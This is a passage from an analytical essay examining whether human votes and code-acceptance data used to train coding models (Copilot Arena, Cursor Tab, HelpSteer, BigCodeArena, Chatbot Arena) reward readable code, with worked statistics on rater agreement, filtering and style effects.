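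Running the programs also seems to make the votes fairly repeatable. Two experts with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 of the conversations without knowing the original verdicts. They had to run every program, interact with it and decide within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The experts agreed with each other in 83.2% of cases, ten points above the rate for InstructGPT's contractors, who judged a broader mix of tasks. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreements to how the programs behaved in use, not to their source code. Even when both programs worked, people could differ over how each one handled inputs or error messages.

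Nobody tracked what voters looked at, but several details suggest that the running program drew attention away from the source code. Zhuo and colleagues describe the design as a shift from inspecting code to "functionality-driven assessment". Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people used a program's interface, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Those times exclude any reading of the code before or afterwards, so they aren't proof that people skipped it. In later turns, though, visitors mostly asked for extra features. One person who had requested an event planner tried out the form, complained that it was "very boring looking" and asked for emojis and brighter colours.

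The platform also limited how well models could organise their code, because it instructed them to put each program, whatever its size, in a single file. A model could still divide the file into sensible functions, but it could not put a game's rules and graphics in separate files, as a maintainer of a larger project might want.

One could also argue that running the code helps voters judge readability. A CodePrefBench developer may have spent much of those seven minutes finding out whether a program worked. BigCodeArena voters can see that almost at once, so a conscientious voter has more time to compare the structure of two programs that both run. Voters could also say which answer was more maintainable, in one of several optional questions. But Zhuo and colleagues base their rankings on the overall vote and break it down by language, environment and topic, so the published results don't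 show whether maintainability affected the vote.

I guess that most visitors judged the display rather than the code. If someone asked for a delivery-fee calculator and received two web pages, one built around program A and the other around program B, both would return the same fees, and the visitor would probably vote for the page with the nicer button. Later platforms have continued in the same direction. Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, describes its newer Code Arena as a test of how well models build complete applications, in which the platform logs "every prompt, render, and action".

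### Choosing code to keep

Programmers' choices about which suggestions to accept in their own editors are a promising place to look for a readability signal. Unlike visitors to a voting site, programmers who accept a suggestion have to work with the code afterwards, so they have more reason to care whether they can understand and change it. They can also see the surrounding file, which NVIDIA's raters could not. And an editor suggestion usually comes without headings or a friendly explanation.

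*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices of this kind with a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. As a programmer types, the extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. The programmer can accept the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, and each acceptance counts as a vote. Programmers who like neither keep typing.

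Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions during those months, or nearly 400 per vote, so the votes come from the small minority of cases in which someone accepted a suggestion. By April 2025 the total had passed 25,000, according to AIhub's *Copilot Arena* (2025).

The median time from seeing the suggestions to voting was seven seconds. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that users considered both suggestions before accepting one. Seven seconds is long enough to notice a familiar pattern or an obviously wrong variable. But by default a suggestion could be up to 20 lines long, enough for either delivery-fee program. Few people could read both programs in seven seconds, let alone work out which would be easier to change.

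Users took the top suggestion 86% of the time, even though the extension put the models in random order. Position affected their choices far more than one would expect if they were comparing the two suggestions carefully. The median time for choosing the top suggestion was six seconds, too long for a reflexive press of Tab. Choosing the bottom one took nine seconds, and longer when the two suggestions were similar. Plausibly, many people read the top suggestion first, accepted it if it was good enough, and compared the two only if it wasn't.

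Random order stops position from favouring any one model, but it does not restore the information lost when people ignore the second suggestion. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 72% of users take whatever is on top and the other 28% choose on merit. Half of the second group will also pick the top suggestion, which gives the observed 86%. If 60% of those who choose on merit prefer program A to program B, as in the earlier example, A wins 52.8% of all votes: 36% from people who don't compare and saw it on top, plus 16.8% on merit.

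A reward model trained on those votes would give A a bonus of ln(0.528/0.472), or about 0.11, instead of the 0.41 it would get from the undiluted preference. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training to the optimum would then raise A's share of the two programs from 10% to about 25%, rather than to 87%. So some of the readability signal remains, as long as the people who compare the programs care about readability.

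Chi and colleagues also tested whether length and speed influenced the votes by adding both to the same kind of statistical model that turns preferences into scores. Longer suggestions did better, with a coefficient of 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). The gap between the strongest and weakest of the ten coding models was about 0.23, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because length was measured on a normalised scale. Extra length could mean that a suggestion did more of the job or that it was padded. Chi and colleagues did not score the suggestions for readability, so the effect of readability can't be compared with that of length.

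The result for speed is less clear. Slower models did somewhat worse, with a coefficient of −0.17, but the interval reached zero. The extension also showed the suggestions only when both were ready, so users could not see which model had been slow, and the coefficient may reflect other differences between fast and slow models. Speed did affect whether people voted at all, because the longer they waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. The researchers changed how they paired models to reduce the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

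Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes but no higher than 0.10 with the three test-based benchmarks. They conclude that human feedback probably reflects aspects of performance that such benchmarks do not measure. Readability could be one of these aspects, but so could a better match with the kinds of task people really work on, which is the explanation the researchers pursue. The correlations are rough because each comparison included ten models or fewer.

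*Copilot Arena* records what programmers chose, but not whether the code helped them. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers who worked with seven models, through either automatic suggestions or a chat window. In the chat version, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), programmers could ask questions and copy code from the answers into their editor. Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the difference in scores.

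Copying code from a chat is a decision to use it, much like pressing Tab to accept a completion. Readable code might make that decision easier and speed up the work that follows, since a programmer has to understand the code before fitting it into a program. Productivity would then partly reflect readability. But it would equally reflect whether the code worked the first time, and someone finishing a set task has little reason to think about who will maintain the result.

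### Training on accepted suggestions

Copilot Arena collected users' choices to rank models, but at least one company has used similar choices directly as a training reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says it trains Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accept and reject. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions frequently during the day so that each can learn from reactions to its own suggestions.

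The purpose of the reward was to stop Tab from interrupting people with suggestions they did not want. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of Cursor's work, training encourages the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above a target. A simple reward has this effect. Call the target t, and let an accepted suggestion earn 1 − t, a rejected one −t, and silence 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

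p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For example, with a target of 25%, the model gains 0.75 from an acceptance and loses 0.25 from a rejection, so it should make a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Readability can affect this reward only through p, the chance that a programmer accepts the suggestion. If programmers accept suggestions like program A 40% of the time and equally correct ones like program B 36% of the time, showing A earns an average of 0.15 and showing B earns 0.11. That would be a readability signal, and with hundreds of millions of requests a day, even a small difference could matter. If programmers accept both equally often, A and B earn the same average reward, as they would from an automated test.

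The published results do not show whether raters ran the code, read it, or used it. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version of Cursor Tab released on September 12, 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes on comparable traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly become better at withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. This is useful to a programmer trying to concentrate, but it is not much evidence that the accepted code itself had changed.

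RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, built by slightly modifying an existing coding assistant. If the user presses Tab, the assistant reports the suggestion as accepted. If the user does something else, or does not press Tab within ten seconds, it reports a rejection. These reports serve directly as the reward, without a separate reward model.

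The ten-second limit could work for or against readable code. Code that a programmer grasps immediately is more likely to earn its reward in time, and being quick to grasp is close to what readability means. But the rule treats a careful reader who runs out of time the same as an uninterested one. In Copilot Arena, people who chose the bottom suggestion took a median of nine seconds. Many who think that hard about a suggestion would exceed RLinf's limit, and the model would be trained as if they had disliked it. Short, conventional suggestions are also the quickest to judge, so a model could do well by finishing obvious lines without learning to organise a larger piece of code.

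Other companies give less detail. GitHub reports that it used reinforcement learning to improve Copilot's next edit suggestions, which serve a similar purpose to Tab's, but this alone does not show that it rewarded acceptance, because reinforcement learning can use many different rewards. Cursor has extended its method to its Composer model, which it also trains on live interactions with users, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news summary of a company post dated March 26. An agent can write far more code than Tab between one human reaction and the next, so the user has more structure to judge and is probably less likely to read all of it.

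Acceptance is best understood as a sign that a suggestion looked right at the time. Looking right depends partly on matching the surrounding code, which overlaps with readability because consistent names and familiar patterns make a file easier to follow. But a suggestion can also match bad code. In a file full of nested conditions and repeated numbers, program B would fit in better than program A, and a programmer in a hurry might reasonably prefer it.

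A better measure would track what happens to code after the user accepts it. Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions of their platform could measure persistence, meaning how much of an accepted suggestion remains in the file later. That would catch code that people accept and then delete or rewrite once they have read it properly. It would still take a long time to distinguish the two delivery-fee programs, because both work and would probably stay unchanged until the shop changed its prices.

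## Do programmers agree on which code is more readable?

Programmers agree to some extent. When many people rate the same code, their average ratings separate the clearest snippets from the most confusing ones. But when experts choose between two programs that both work, their votes vary widely, and a preference dataset usually has only a few votes on each pair.

Raters can disagree and still produce a readability signal. Even a consistent 60:40 preference for the cleaner program would be enough, if that preference exists and remains after developers combine the votes.

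### Experts choosing between working programs

The most direct evidence comes from *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (May 2026). The researchers assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with both programs in a pair solving the same problem. The programs differed in commenting in 765 pairs, in computational complexity (how running time or memory use grows with the input) in 1,030, in modularity in 706 and in readability in 442. The raters were 73 experts with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. Three of them rated each pair.

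The experts saw the problem, both programs, and a note on how the programs differed, such as minimal versus extensive commenting. They then rated which program they would choose in their daily work, from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale has no midpoint, so every expert had to favor one program.

To measure disagreement, the researchers averaged the gaps between the three votes on each pair. One pair contained two versions of a Fibonacci function, one with many more comments, and the votes were 5, 1 and 1. The gaps are 4, 4 and 0, so the score is 2.67. The table shows the averages over all pairs. Its last column compares them with random voting, where each of the six points is equally likely and the mean gap is 35/18, or about 1.94.

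| What differed | Mean gap between two experts | Share of the random gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 | 99% |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 93% |
| Complexity | 1.67 | 86% |
| Readability | 1.49 | 77% |

On commenting, two experts' votes differed about as much as two random votes would. Careless voting could produce that gap, but so could careful voting if half the experts always wanted more comments and half always wanted fewer. The experts noticed the differences in commenting but disagreed about which code they preferred. The researchers had admitted only people who sorted eight test pairs by commenting, modularity or complexity without a mistake.

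Readability has the smallest gap, which looks like a degree of agreement. But the mean gap mixes the direction of a vote with its strength. Here are two invented panels of experts voting on a pair:

| Vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with no common preference | 6% | 20% | 24% | 24% | 20% | 6% | 1.50 |
| Panel that mostly prefers B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.50 |

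In the first panel, half the experts favour each program, so their preferences would give a reward model no signal. In the second, 80% favour B, which is a strong signal. Both panels have the same mean gap, and the published 1.49 is consistent with either. The researchers left out the standard measures of agreement because they regard these preferences as subjective and did not want to treat one answer as correct.

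The experts also chose which program they would use for work, which is slightly different from judging which is more readable. Someone can find one program easier to read and still choose the other because it runs faster. When the researchers surveyed 25 programmers before building the dataset, they presented readability as a trade-off with computing resources. They selected the readability pairs with a formula based on surface features such as line length, loops and comments, so an expert who voted for the "less readable" program may have disagreed with the formula.

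The study's result on modularity may be the most relevant to the delivery-fee programs. The study measures modularity as the number of functions and modules divided by the number of lines. Program A, which gives each pricing rule its own function, scores 0.21, and program B scores 0.06. This difference of 0.15 is larger than the average difference in the study's modularity pairs (0.086). Experts who were shown those pairs disagreed almost as much as random voters would. A majority might still prefer A, but that isn't a safe assumption.

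Some experts also explained their votes. One pair of programs used different methods to find the longest sequence of characters that two strings share. One expert liked the second program because its comments were "much more precise". Another thought the same program lacked comments explaining its steps.

### Scoring one snippet at a time

In most older readability studies, people scored single snippets from 1 (very unreadable) to 5 (very readable). Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) re-examined two datasets from such studies in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*. For the first, Buse and Weimer had 120 people, mainly computer science students, rate 100 short pieces of Java. For the second, Scalabrino and colleagues had nine computer science students rate 200 complete Java methods.

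The average scores show that programmers agree to some extent. In Buse and Weimer's data, the snippets' averages form two clusters, one more readable than the other. If the raters had scored at random, averages of 120 ratings would have bunched around a single value. A third dataset, by Dorn, in which 5,468 developers rated 360 snippets, also suggests some agreement, since a model based on features of the code reached a correlation of 0.72 with people's judgements.

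Individual verdicts are much harder to predict. Some of Buse and Weimer's raters gave a 5 to a fragment with poor indentation and cryptic names, and others gave it a 1. Vitale and colleagues suggest that those who gave it a 5 liked its brevity. They sorted the scores into "unreadable" (1 or 2), "neutral" (3) and "readable" (4 or 5), then used the most common label for each snippet to predict each person's verdict. This prediction was correct for 85% of the "readable" verdicts in Scalabrino's data and 78% in Buse and Weimer's, but for only 42% and 49% of the "unreadable" ones.

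Individual developers were also inconsistent in their own ratings. Vitale and colleagues randomly drew 384 pairs of snippets from each dataset, with both snippets in a pair scored by the same developer. Two of the researchers looked for any rational reason for the two scores, and a third settled their disagreements. They found none for 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer and 23% of those from Scalabrino. The test was lenient, because a developer who scored descriptive names below cryptic ones still counted as consistent as long as the code contained a difference to react to.

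These figures probably overstate the problem for preference pairs. A person who scores a hundred snippets may mean something different by "3" at the end than at the beginning, and comparing two programs side by side avoids that drift. The checks also involved judgement, since the first two researchers disagreed on 15% of the Scalabrino pairs. But some of the inconsistency probably carries over, and it limits how well raters can agree with one another. Vitale and colleagues note that it hardly affects a snippet's average score, though this is less reassuring when there are three raters instead of 120.

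### Firm tastes that cancel out

Programmers can also disagree with one another even when each is consistent in their own judgments. Guerra, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *How do annotations affect Java code readability?*, showed 332 developers 15 pairs of Java snippets and asked which snippet in each pair was more readable. Both snippets did the same thing, but one used ordinary object-oriented code and the other used annotations, which are tags such as "@Table" that specify how other software should treat a piece of code.

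The developers did not agree on any of the five kinds of annotation. Neither their programming experience nor their familiarity with annotations explained the disagreement. However, around half of them either consistently favoured annotations or consistently opposed them.

Suppose half the raters belong to each camp. A rater's camp would predict every vote they cast, but a reward model is trained only on the pooled votes, which split 50:50. If three raters were drawn at random for each pair, the majority would favour annotations on about half the pairs and oppose them on the rest, depending on who was drawn.

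How much raters agree depends on how the two programs differ. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Santos and Gerosa, also based on pairs of snippets, that identified some coding practices as good for readability and others as bad. In another survey they cite, developers found that lambda expressions (short unnamed functions) made older Java code more readable. Most programmers could well dislike Program B's deep nesting, even if they can't agree on how many comments or helper functions a program should have.

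### What pooling does to a weak preference

Before training a reward model, a developer has to combine several votes into one label. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues converted the six possible verdicts into numbers from −3 to 3, without a zero. They removed any sample that a rater had rejected as having no valid answer. Of the three to five votes on each remaining sample, they kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart. They averaged the three votes and rounded to the nearest whole number. They did not train their reward models on samples with a result of 0, which is a tie.

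Suppose two programs are equally correct and differ only in how clean they are. Three raters judge the pair independently. Each sees a slight difference and votes 1 or −1. This is plausible because the guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of personal preference. Each rater favours the cleaner program with probability 0.6.

All three favour the cleaner program with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and all three favour the other with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Otherwise the vote splits two to one, the average of 1/3 or −1/3 rounds to 0, and the pair drops out of training. So only 28% of the pairs remain, and in 77% of those (0.216/0.28) all three favour the cleaner program.

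The table compares this with two simpler ways of labelling 1,000 such pairs. The last column is the bonus a reward model would learn to give the cleaner program.

| Method | Pairs left | Share favouring the cleaner program | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 1,000 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 65% | 0.61 |
| Average, round and drop ties | 280 | 77% | 1.22 |

NVIDIA's method makes the weak preference look stronger. The gap is three times as large as with single votes, because ln(0.6³/0.4³) is 3 × ln(0.6/0.4). With a drift penalty of β = 1, training to the optimum would raise program A's share of the two delivery-fee programs from 10% to 27%, compared with 14% for single votes. Averaging and rounding therefore preserve a readability signal and strengthen it on the pairs that remain.

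However, few such pairs remain. When one program is plainly broken, raters mostly agree, so the pair stays in the dataset. If a dataset began with 1,000 pairs of each kind and kept all of the broken ones, readability pairs would fall from half of the data to 22%. NVIDIA's training method further reduces the influence of readability pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues introduced a reward-model loss that multiplies each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, and they used it again for HelpSteer3-Preference. If every broken program lost by 3 points and every readability preference had a strength of 1, the readability pairs would carry about 9% of the total weight.

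In the actual code samples, overall preferences cluster around "better", one step above "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendor, Scale AI, may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements. If raters feel strongly about readability, a conflict such as 2 against −1 is too wide for the filter, which drops the sample unless extra votes produce three that are close enough.

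The number of raters matters too. If five people each report a slight preference, at least three of them must favour the same program. The filter keeps three votes from that side, so every pair ends up with a unanimous verdict, even if the raters chose by tossing coins. If each rater had a 0.6 probability of favouring the cleaner program, 68% of the verdicts would favour it.

### High agreement after filtering

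That last case is a reason for caution about NVIDIA's figure. Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.897 for code, well above the 0.8 that they treat as strong. They use a form of Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) that weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. But they calculated the figure after discarding outlying votes and samples with wide disagreement, and they give no figure for the raw votes on code.

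A filter like this can produce high agreement by itself. If three raters each pick one of the six verdicts at random, there are 216 equally likely combinations, and in 60 of them the votes lie within two points of one another. If the filter keeps only those 60, the average squared distance between two raters' votes is 1.47, compared with 8.6 for unrelated votes with the same overall distribution. The weighted kappa is then 1 − 1.47/8.6, or about 0.83, which would pass as strong agreement.

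NVIDIA's raters agreed more often than they would have by guessing. If three raters had voted at random, this step would have removed 72% of the samples, but it removed only 10% from HelpSteer2-Preference, which contains no code. Wang and colleagues reported agreement of 0.489 for that dataset's raw votes, 0.843 after the filter, and 0.878 after they also removed the 22% of samples that came out as ties. The raters therefore agreed moderately, and the filtering made their agreement look much stronger.

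Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, give a similar comparison for scores on separate qualities, again without code:

| Quality scored | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |
| Complexity of language | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |

Part of the improvement was real, because Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines along the way. But they and their vendor also excluded raters who often disagreed with others, and discarded about half of all annotations. Coherence, which includes whether a person can follow the answer, is the closest of the five to readability, and raters initially agreed on it least. This may be partly a statistical effect, because most answers scored near the top for coherence, and when scores hardly vary, a few differences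 can lower kappa.

Even a high kappa for the raw votes on code would not show whether raters agree about readability. They give one overall verdict, and they may agree because one of the programs crashes. Weighting by squared distance adds to the problem, because a disagreement between 1 and −1 counts as 4, while one between 3 and −3 counts as 36. In a dataset with many clear differences in correctness, raters could vote at random on every pair that differs only in readability and hardly change the overall kappa.

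The filter also removes the samples most likely to show differences in taste. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took wide disagreement as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. That rule is sensible for producing clean training data, but finding out whether programmers agree about readability would require the unfiltered votes on pairs of equally correct programs.

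### The cost of detecting a small preference

How many votes would it take to establish a lean? Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple approximation. Let δ be the distance of the true split from 50:50, so that a 60:40 split has δ = 0.1. The number of votes needed, leaving out ties, is

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

This many votes give a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the lean quadruples the cost.

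| True split | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70:30 | 66 |
| 60:40 | 263 |
| 55:45 | 1,052 |
| 52.8:47.2 | about 3,350 |

The last row is the diluted split from the Copilot Arena example.

At the CodePrefBench developers' rate of 7.8 minutes and about $2 per judgement, detecting a 60:40 preference would take 34 hours of work and cost about $535. Detecting a 55:45 preference would cost about $2,100. Any large laboratory could afford either test, but it would have to run it deliberately, on pairs that differ only in readability, because ordinary preference data mixes readability with everything else raters care about.

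Filtering doesn't reduce the number of votes needed for detection. In the pooling example, the surviving pairs split 77:23, so about 36 of them would be enough. But getting 36 surviving pairs takes about 128 pairs with three votes each, or about 383 votes. Without filtering, 263 single votes on different pairs would be enough.

Lee applied the formula to BigCodeArena, the voting site that runs both programs before people choose. Of the 66 pairs of models with at least ten decisive votes, 27 (41%) were near-ties, with votes split 60:40 or closer. Their median lean was 4.9 percentage points. Confirming a lean of that size takes about 1,100 votes by the formula, although the paper gives 1,364. The dataset has 4,731 votes, or at most 72 per pair on average.

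The 41% is a rough estimate. With only ten votes, chance typically moves the observed split by about 16 points, so some pairs that look nearly tied probably have a clear favorite, and vice versa. Lee also counted pairs of models, not pairs of programs, so two models could tie even if voters agreed completely about every pair of programs, as long as each model won half the time.

Lee suggests that preferences about code depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface quality, which running a program does not fully reveal. The votes don't measure these influences separately. Even thousands of votes often failed to establish which of two models people preferred overall, so the separate effect of readability will be harder still to find in such data unless it dominates people's choices.

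Lee stresses that failing to detect a preference doesn't prove there is none, so the size of the earlier studies matters. With 332 developers, Guerra and colleagues had enough answers on each pair to detect a split of roughly 59:41, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the only reason they found no consensus. The 2026 expert study has three votes on each of its 442 readability pairs, or 1,326 in total. If those votes were independent, they would be enough to detect a 55:45 lean. A count of how many votes went to the more readable program would be more informative about a readability signal than the mean gap of 1.49.

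## Did explanations, comments and formatting count for more than the code?

Programmers who disagree about which of two pieces of code is better may still agree about which answer is better. One answer might explain the code confidently in numbered steps, while the other contains only a function. If raters mostly voted for the better explanation, preference training taught models to present code well, whether or not the code itself was good.

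Presentation swayed people's votes, but the measured effects are modest, and several are weaker for coding prompts than for other topics. The more worrying evidence is that readers are less likely to notice mistakes in a fluent, confident answer. Someone who has stopped looking for mistakes is probably not studying the structure of the code either.

### Preferring the wrong answer

The best-known study of this problem in programming is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023). They gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and compared its answers with human answers marked as accepted. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. That error rate is long out of date, but how people read the answers is still informative.

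Twelve participants (seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer) compared two answers to each question, shown in the same fonts and code format. They could look things up and run the code, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes, enough for about five of the eight questions, and together they produced 56 pairs of ratings.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (62.5%) incorrectly, which makes the 77% less striking. If participants judged all eight questions equally often, they chose ChatGPT's answer about 43% of the time when it was wrong and 21% when it was right. They chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times in total, so the gap could easily be due to chance or to the particular questions.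 Still, there is no sign that participants chose ChatGPT's answers less often when they were wrong.

Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. When Kabir and colleagues asked why, seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. Every participant tested code from at least one answer. They tended to miss mistakes when checking an answer meant running it in a programming environment or reading long documentation.

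The study doesn't show that presentation counted for more than substance overall. On average, participants rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, and they mostly voted accordingly. They also guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have influenced some votes. Nobody rated the readability of the code. In the wider set of answers, 54% of the incorrect ones misunderstood the question or a concept, while 28% contained faulty code.

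In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT wrote more formally than humans and used more language that people associate with confidence. Humans more often warned about a solution's side effects. These warnings help whoever maintains the code, but they can make an answer sound less certain.

### Confidence and first impressions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers by telling language models to respond either in a cautious and uncertain way or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They hid these instructions from the raters. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with no code. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error.

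The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A confident tone may raise scores, or better answers may sound more confident, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which. The missed errors are stronger evidence that tone influenced the crowdworkers, because the researchers had their own error count for comparison.

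Another of their tests suggests how this happens. They showed raters some answers next to the wrong prompt, such as a description of one product under the name of another. The mismatch didn't make the answers less factual or more self-contradictory, but raters marked them down on both counts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge each aspect of it, a bias psychologists call the halo effect.

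A halo effect could make separate ratings of code quality a less reliable readability signal, because a rater who likes the explanation may sincerely score the program as clearer too. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested separate scores for text. It reports that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

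Experienced engineers may be harder to mislead. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters would reduce the halo effect, and NVIDIA used at least detailed guidelines and experienced engineers when it collected ratings of code. But explanations still misled the participants in the Stack Overflow study, who could program.

### How much is style worth in votes?

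Large voting sites make it possible to estimate the effect of presentation in numbers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the researchers behind Chatbot Arena added style to the statistical model they use for ranking. In simplified form, the chance that the answer from model A beats the answer from model B becomes

P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here s is a model's underlying strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that difference. σ is the same function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. For length, z starts as the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalised the values so it could compare the weights.

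The table gives the weights with all four features in the model. The last column shows the chance of winning for an answer that is one unit ahead in an otherwise even contest. This assumes that one unit is one standard deviation, the usual meaning of normalising.

| Feature | Weight | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% |
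| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length mattered far more than the other three features. But when LMSYS left length out of the statistical model, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and the weight for bold text to 0.056, presumably because long answers also tend to contain more formatting. Correcting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

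These weights are on the same scale as a reward gap, so we can compare them with a preference for readable code. A 60:40 preference for the cleaner program corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and a 55:45 preference to 0.20. An answer one unit ahead on all four style features gains 0.32, which would overturn the 55:45 preference but not the 60:40 one. A difference of two units in length alone would overturn either.

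A large bonus for presentation doesn't necessarily cancel a bonus for readable code, because one answer can earn both. Suppose the bonuses add up, and the model is as likely to write a good explanation around program A, the tidier of the two delivery-fee programs, as around program B. Then training, at its ideal end point, still multiplies the odds of writing A by e^(d/β), however much raters like the explanation. Problems arise when presentation and code affect each other. A persuasive explanation might lead raters to skip the code, which shrinks d. A model might also make its code longer to look thorough, which would make the code harder to follow.

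LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. No one randomly assigned short and long versions of the same answer to voters, so longer answers may win partly because they are better, for example when they work through a problem step by step.

### Votes on code

LMSYS did not publish separate weights for coding prompts. The closest it came was a ranking for "hard prompts", where the correction had similar effects. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Wang and colleagues note that over half the prompts in Arena Hard, a benchmark built from challenging Chatbot Arena requests, involve solving coding problems, so the "hard prompts" category probably includes plenty of code too.

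Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, does separate coding from other topics. It uses votes from 2024 and 2025 on the same site, by then called LMArena. Of its 128,850 English-language comparisons, 13.5% were about coding. Caoui's model lets the value of each feature vary with the prompt's content, so a table can help an answer about travel plans but make no difference to one about a sorting function.

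Voters seem to have been less swayed by style on coding prompts than on others. Formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical advice, and bold text made little difference in coding. Longer answers did better on every topic, but length helped most outside coding and mathematics. A positive tone generally won votes but was slightly unpopular in coding answers (average coefficient −0.10). More complex language did better in coding answers but worse in answers to most requests for practical advice.

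Confidence had a less simple effect than in the crowdworker study. Across all topics, tentative answers lost votes compared with neutral ones (−0.22), but assertive answers lost a little too (−0.04). Tentative answers did worse than neutral ones in each topic, which could be a problem for code. A caveat such as "this assumes the order total is never negative" is useful to a maintainer, but an answer that includes it might lose votes for sounding unsure.

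Caoui also estimates how much more value users got from the models available in July 2025 than from those available a year earlier. For coding, 71% of the gain came from greater model intelligence and 29% from response features such as tone, formatting, length and ease of reading. For the average user, 61% came from intelligence. Caoui measures ease of reading by the length of sentences and words in the prose.

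None of Caoui's variables describes the code itself, so any preference voters had for well-organised programs would be mixed into the estimates of each model's general quality, along with correctness and everything else the model did well. The 71% is evidence against the claim that style decided most coding votes, but it doesn't measure how much of the rest was a preference for readable code.

A chat answer can be longer because it includes an explanation, or because its code handles more cases, has more comments or repeats itself. In Copilot Arena, programmers chose between code suggestions without explanations in their editors, and longer code still did better. The preference for length therefore can't be only a preference for explanations.

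More recent work is another reason to be cautious about any single formatting weight. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site, and identifies bold text and varied vocabulary as the two most stable correlates of winning, whereas bold text had the smallest weight in LMSYS's analysis. The French votes covered general conversation in another language and different models. Formatting features also tend to occur together, so it's hard to say which of them voters noticed.

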